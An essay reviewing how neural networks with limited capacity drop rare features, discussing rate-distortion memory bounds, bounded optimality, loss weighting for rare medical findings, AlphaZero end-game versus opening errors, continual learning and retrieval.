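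### Spreading memory over many facts

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study a model that has to answer questions instead of judging claims. There are N questions, each with K equally likely answers. The learner sees the answers to M of them and can store B bits. Its error rate over all the questions is at least

(M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K).

The second term comes from guessing answers the model has never seen. In the first term, δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate on answers stored at an average of r bits each. It is zero when r is at least log₂ K and positive for any smaller r. A model can therefore get a question wrong because the answer was missing from its training data or because it stored the answer too imprecisely.

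Suppose a learner with 160 bits of memory has seen 500 answers, each with ten possible values. Each answer takes 3.32 bits, so the memory can hold about 48 of them. Storing 48 and guessing the rest would give about 93 correct answers. The lowest possible error rate for this memory is 0.653, which means about 174 correct answers. To approach that rate, the learner has to encode all 500 answers together. It chooses, from the lists it can store, the one that matches the true list in the most places, but it can't choose which answers will be wrong.

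The frequency threshold depends on the loss function as well as on the need to store facts in advance. If the goal is to get as many answers right as possible, the marginal value of memory allocated to a group of facts is highest for the first small fraction of a bit, and it grows without limit as the amount approaches zero. An ideal learner with this goal would therefore allocate a little memory even to very rare facts. Language models usually train on log loss instead, under which each stored bit of a fact has the same value, and this produces a sharp frequency threshold.

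Wang and colleagues tested the general pattern by teaching language models random facts through small sets of added weights. Error on the facts the models had seen rose with the number of facts, but with more added weights, it took more facts for the error to rise. Error on unseen facts stayed near chance. As the number of facts grew, the models failed on reworded questions before they failed on direct ones, which suggests that some failures were in recall. The experiments support a limit on usable memory, but Wang and colleagues don't claim that the models approach the ideal code, and the size of the added weights is only a rough measure of B.

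### Whether a consumer and a machine are the same object

Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, argues that economic theory needs no separate account of artificial agents. A consumer and a machine are both channels that compress their surroundings to a limited number of bits and act on the result. With unlimited capacity, either would always choose the best action, and with none it would follow its default. Bhandari describes a deep network as a series of such channels, one for each layer. Bhandari claims only that the same building block and optimisation problem can describe both consumers and machines.

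The comparison is reasonable for a layer's width. Width limits the network on each input, much as a channel's capacity limits it on each decision, so rare features need little of either. But a layer is limited by its number of dimensions and the fixed way they are read, rather than by a number of bits. In the pentagon experiment, the network dropped the rarest feature because keeping it caused interference even on inputs where the feature was absent, which wouldn't happen in a channel with an ideal code.

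The comparison is much weaker for the weights. Bhandari measures capacity in bits per use, which leaves out the space a fact takes up when the network isn't using it. The same objection applies to the consumer, since people also have limited memories. Gabaix assumes that the agent already has thousands of variables in long-term memory and only has to choose which ones to think about. The theory can treat consumers and machines alike partly because it leaves out what either has to store.

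Large language models may fit Gabaix's description better than small ones do. Their errors on Wikipedia facts were mostly failures of recall, which reasoning partly fixed. Using more computation to retrieve a stored fact is somewhat like using more effort to attend to something. However, the experiments don't show that a model recalls facts according to their value for the task, as Gabaix's agent would.

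These theories also include a penalty for using information, which is usually absent from network training. Any such penalty then has to come indirectly, from the network's size or from settings such as weight decay. Leibfried and Braun added an explicit penalty when they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. It penalised outputs that departed from their average across all inputs, and it reduced overfitting about as well as other common methods.

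Access to outside documents makes a language model more like Sims's agent. Guo and Li, and Wang and colleagues, both note that retrieval moves facts out of the weights, so memory no longer limits how many facts the model can use. A model that can search for an obscure museum's opening year has to process the answer only when someone asks for it. It then matters much less that the question is rare, although the model still has to search when it needs to and find the right document.

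## Whether dropping rare features is rational, and by whose standard

A network that has not stored an obscure museum's opening year, and can't look it up, will get a question about it wrong. There may be a good reason for the omission, since the space may have been more useful for something else. There are good arguments for and against calling this rational, and a third view is that its rationality depends on the designer.

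### The case for calling it rational

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging a machine by the best program it could run. The classical standard asks an agent to take the best action every time, but working out the best action takes time and memory that real machines don't have. Their alternative, *bounded optimality*, picks out the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

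where M is the machine, E is the set of environments it may face, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in E.

Suppose a mail-sorting machine has 6 seconds for each letter. One procedure reads 50 per cent of postcodes correctly in 5 seconds, and another reads 70 per cent correctly in 7 seconds. If these are the only procedures available, the bounded-optimal program uses the faster one. It misreads letters that the slower procedure would have read correctly, but no other program does better on that machine.

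The definition applies naturally to a trained network. The architecture is the machine, each setting of the weights is a program, the data distribution is the environment, and utility is the negative of the loss. The weights with the lowest expected loss are then bounded-optimal, even if they leave some features out. When the small autoencoder dropped the rarest of five features, the pentagon that would have kept it had a higher loss, so by this standard dropping the feature was not a mistake.

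Whether dropping a rare feature is rational depends on which resource we take to be limited. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, limit the average amount of information an agent processes when it makes a decision. That limit gives the agent little reason to neglect something just because it is rare, so a network that drops a rare but useful feature may look irrational by their standard and still be bounded-optimal. Bounded optimality seems the fairer standard for weights, which have to store everything in advance.

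### The case against

Gradient descent adjusts the weights during training, and the rare feature ends up with no direction to represent it. No part of the network compares the feature with the alternatives, so the network doesn't neglect it in the way a person neglects something they could have attended to.

Part of this objection is about terminology. Russell and Subramanian define agents by what they do and don't require them to deliberate or to represent their own utility functions. Even a fixed table of responses could be bounded-optimal by their standard.

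The other part is more serious, because a person can respond when the stakes rise. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed experiments that varied the reward for a correct answer. In one, people looked at 100 red and blue balls and judged whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer gave them a chance of winning a cash prize, and that chance ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. They were right 67 per cent of the time when the chance was lowest and 75 per cent when it was highest.

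If people's capacity had been fixed, they should have looked just as carefully when the reward was lowest, since greater accuracy would have earned them more then too. Their behaviour didn't fit a fixed capacity in several kinds of task, including counting balls and recognising shapes. The exception was judging angles, where higher rewards made no clear difference, perhaps because extra effort doesn't help much on that task.

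Unlike these people, a network with fixed weights can't use a feature it has dropped, however much depends on the answer. A language model can reason for longer about an important question, which often helps it recall a stored fact, but reasoning can't recover an arbitrary fact that training never stored.

Even a firm that sensibly makes no plan for an unlikely crisis is helpless when one comes. We judge the firm's rationality by its planning, and the equivalent for a network is its training.

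### A choice on the designer's behalf

This suggests the third answer, that training allocates capacity as if it were choosing for the designer. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) defends this way of talking. Economists ask whether a person or a factory behaves as if it were solving a simple optimisation problem, without assuming that the problem describes its inner workings. We can ask the same about a training algorithm.

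The goal then comes from outside the network. Russell and Subramanian treat utility as external to the agent, as a statement of the problem its designer has to solve. Someone packing a small toolbox may sensibly leave out a tool they need once a decade, but that doesn't make the toolbox rational.

I think this is the most accurate of the three descriptions, but it makes dropping rare features rational only under three conditions, any of which can fail. Training has to find weights close to the best ones, the loss has to measure what the designer cares about, and the network has to be used in an environment like the one it was trained for.

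### Does training find the best weights?

Russell and Subramanian prove that learning can produce a nearly bounded-optimal program for their simple agents, which run a sequence of decision procedures. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one of its size, and each estimate of a procedure's quality is off by at most ε_q, then with high probability the finished program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2ε_q. But the proof assumes a learning algorithm that reliably finds nearly the best procedure of a given size, and gradient descent on a deep network isn't guaranteed to do that.

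In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin and colleagues trained an image classifier to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, about 1.3 per cent of which had that label. The loss weighted errors on X-rays with pneumonia by β and errors on the rest by 1 − β, and they tested β values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. They averaged predictions over many training runs to reduce noise.

The networks produced good outputs given what they had learned. With β = 0.99, for example, an X-ray with a 1 per cent chance of pneumonia should get a score of 0.5, and the scores shifted roughly as the weights required.

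The researchers separately examined what the networks had learned by adjusting the predictions from each training weight to suit each of the three losses and comparing the results.

| Loss used for scoring | Trained with β = 0.7 | Trained with β = 0.9 | Trained with β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

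All losses are in hundredths. If training picked the best option available to the architecture, the networks trained on each loss would do best on that loss. Instead, the networks trained with β = 0.7 had the lowest loss in every row. The researchers reject (p = 0.001) capacity-constrained learning, in which an algorithm picks the best of a fixed set of options.

The adjustment only shifts the output by a constant on the log-odds scale, which a network with a logistic output could do by changing one bias. Better weights therefore existed, and training did not find them. The measured shortfall is under 0.4 per cent, but this is only a lower bound, because the comparison covers three ways of training and much better weights might exist that none of them found.

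A looser model, costly learning, did fit. It allows the algorithm to miss a better option, as if some kinds of learning carried a hidden penalty. The model rules out cases where swapping what the networks learned between losses would lower the total loss. Swapping between β = 0.7 and β = 0.99, for instance, would lower one loss by 0.005 but raise the other by 0.012, so that pair is consistent with the model. The fit was narrow, however, and the estimates met all the conditions in only 53 per cent of resampled datasets. The hidden penalty also needn't correspond to any resource the computer uses, and may just be a name for the ways gradient descent falls short.

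So "as if chosen" seems a fair approximation for this classifier, but "the best program for its machine" is a little too strong. Other networks in the toy experiments were much further from the best program. For example, some lost rare features to weight decay even though they were wide enough to represent them.

### When a rare error is an expensive one

Even perfect training minimises only the loss function it is given. Suppose a network that reads medical notes has one dimension left, which can hold only one feature. The candidates are a mild side effect that appears in 1 note in 100 and a dangerous drug interaction that appears in 1 note in 10,000. The network is trained with squared error to output 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent.

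Dropping a feature then increases the loss by the feature's variance, p(1 − p). That variance is 0.0099 for the side effect and 0.0001 for the interaction, so the network should keep the side effect.

Now suppose that missing the interaction does 1,000 times as much harm as any other error. With a weight of w on notes where the feature is present, the best constant output becomes wp/(wp + 1 − p), and the loss from dropping the feature is

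wp(1 − p)/(wp + 1 − p).

For the interaction this comes to 0.0909.

| Feature kept | Ordinary loss | Loss with the interaction weighted by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | 0.0001 | 0.0909 |
| Drug interaction | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The decision reverses at a weight of about 100, the ratio of the two frequencies. Each network is bounded-optimal for one loss and poor for the other. Patients would presumably prefer the second network, but a designer who trains on the ordinary loss will get the first, and its average performance will look normal.

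Weighting the loss by the stakes doesn't always work as intended, though. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) weighted pneumonia 99 times as heavily as other classes when training a chest X-ray classifier. They compared this with training on the ordinary loss and adjusting the predictions for the weights afterwards. Adjusting afterwards gave a weighted loss of 0.749, against 0.805 for weighted training, and the loss was lower in every run and at every stage of training. It also reduced the weighted loss by 27 per cent when cats were weighted 99 to 1 in a standard image dataset. The final classifications improved less, and for two of the four chest conditions they didn't improve at all.

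Autor and colleagues attribute this to the weights' effect on the incentive to learn. With a weight of 99, the best score for an X-ray with a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia is already 0.96, and at 50 per cent it is 0.99. Telling these two cases apart hardly changes the output, so there is little incentive to learn to do it. But they also find that weighting strengthens the incentive at extreme probabilities, so this explanation may be incomplete for a condition as rare as pneumonia, which made up only 0.3 per cent of their training data.

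Their remedy works only if the network has learned something about the rare class. If the medical network has dropped the drug interaction, its output is the same constant whether or not the interaction is present. Adjusting that constant to reflect the stakes lowers the weighted loss only from 0.100 to 0.091, while representing the interaction would lower it to zero. Designers therefore have to find out whether the network has dropped the feature or represents it but gives it too little weight. If the network has dropped it, they need to change the loss or the mixture of training data, or make the network larger.

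### Openings and end-games in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself, is a real example of a system whose training loss differs from what matters. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position, and a search through possible moves uses those estimates to choose a move. Training penalises a wrong estimate in the same way wherever it occurs in the game, although some mistakes matter far more for winning than others.

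In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents of many sizes on four games. The frequencies of positions roughly followed a power law, with exponents between about 0.75 and 1.05. In Connect Four, frequency affected loss more than difficulty did. The networks had lower loss on frequent positions than on rare ones, even though the frequent ones come early in the game and take a conventional solver much longer to evaluate.

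In Oware and checkers, larger networks played better up to a certain size and then got worse. Players of both games capture pieces, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. The 100 most frequent positions in Oware are all openings, but from about rank 164 onwards, end-game positions make up more than 80 per cent. The larger networks predicted end-games better than the smaller ones did, but openings worse. This harms play because openings are crucial, while even a poorly guided search can usually find the right move when few pieces remain.

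The networks' weakness on openings doesn't seem to come from common, trivial end-games taking up capacity needed for these more important positions. Individual openings are the most frequent positions of all, so a network that ranked positions by frequency would keep them first. A shortage of capacity also can't easily explain why the networks with the most capacity did worst on openings.

The largest Oware network's loss on openings fell early in training but later rose, while its loss on end-games kept falling and its average loss improved. Neumann and Gros suggest that the outcomes of openings change as the agents become better players, so the network has to keep relearning them, whereas a nearly finished game has much the same outcome whoever plays it. They hypothesize that the changing targets leave some neurons inactive, and that a large network gets stuck in a solution that fits many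 end-games and too few openings.

They haven't established this mechanism. Simply removing late positions from training doesn't solve the problem, and their loss measurements leave out positions that appeared only once, which are most of the distinct positions in the data. The example is weaker evidence about limited capacity than it is for the claim that the average loss can improve while the errors that matter get worse.

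### When the environment changes

Weights that were optimal during training may stop being optimal when the network is in use. Suppose doctors start prescribing a new combination of drugs, and an interaction that appeared in 1 note in 10,000 now appears in 1 in 20. A network that dropped the interaction will miss it every time until someone retrains the network.

A designer can allow for this in advance, because bounded optimality averages over all the environments a machine may face. If the change has probability r, the interaction's average frequency is

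0.0001(1 − r) + 0.05r.

This exceeds the side effect's frequency of 0.01 when r is above about 0.2. So with ordinary weights, a designer who thinks the change has a 10 per cent chance should still drop the interaction, and that decision is reasonable even if the change happens. If the interaction has a weight of 1,000, the designer should keep it anyway.

Another option is to let the network keep learning. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) propose that a continually learning agent should maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on computation. Researchers often retest these agents on earlier tasks and call a large drop in performance catastrophic forgetting. Under Kumar and colleagues' objective, forgetting something that will never come up again does not lower the agent's average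 reward, and an agent with limited resources has to give up some skills to make room for others.

Forgetting a feature can be the best choice even when that feature will matter again. Suppose an agent has room for one of two features, and the environment alternates between equally long phases in which only one of them matters. If the agent always keeps the same feature, it is wrong half the time. If it switches at the start of each phase and relearning takes 100 steps, it is wrong only during those steps. When phases last 1,000 steps, switching reduces the error rate from 50 to 10 per cent. When they last 150 steps, switching raises it to 67 per cent, so the agent should keep one feature.

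This agent never finishes learning, although the pattern of phases never changes. Kumar and colleagues make the general point in terms of *regret*, the gap between an agent's performance and what it could achieve with full knowledge of what it is trying to learn. In many standard learning problems, regret shrinks towards zero as data accumulates, but some typically remains for an agent with limited capacity in a changing world. Russell and Subramanian had already suggested in their conclusion that a learning agent whose program is too small may have no stable best configuration and will have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

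This doesn't justify all forgetting. Some regression networks forgot a rare task between exposures even though it would come up again, and those of intermediate width had room to keep it. Whether forgetting is a good use of limited capacity depends on whether the task will return, how long relearning takes, and what the agent does with the freed capacity, so an observer can't judge it from the forgetting alone.

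### When the network can look things up

Bounded optimality is relative to a machine, so giving a network access to search or an external memory changes which program is best. Suppose a fact comes up with frequency f, an error on it costs v, and looking it up costs c, including delays and the occasional wrong document. Without search, storing the fact saves fv per example. With search it saves only

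f · min(v, c).

If looking up a fact takes little time and compute, the fact's importance hardly affects whether it is worth storing. The network can leave out even a fact that prevents a disaster, as long as it reliably searches for that fact when it is needed.

Knowing when to search becomes much more valuable when a network can consult a database. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous drug interactions, each appearing in 1 note in 100,000, so that about 1 note in 100 contains one of them. If each missed interaction adds 10 to the loss, a network that has dropped them all has an average loss of 0.1 per note. The network could instead check the database whenever a note mentions two or more drugs, which happens in half of all notes. If each check adds 0.01 to the loss and the checks catch every interaction, the average loss falls to 0.005 per note. The network then needs to represent only one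 common feature, whether a note mentions two or more drugs, instead of 1,000 rare ones. But if a drug interacts dangerously with grapefruit, the note may mention only that drug, in which case the rule won't trigger a search and the network will miss the danger.

Training doesn't automatically take search into account. AlphaZero's value loss scores the network's own estimate of a position, even when search could easily work out the result, so training can use capacity on endgames that the full program could solve by search. Similarly, a language model trained to predict text from its weights alone gets a lower loss for storing a fact that it could later look up. To make the weights optimal for a system that includes search, designers would have to train the network with search available and penalize its use.
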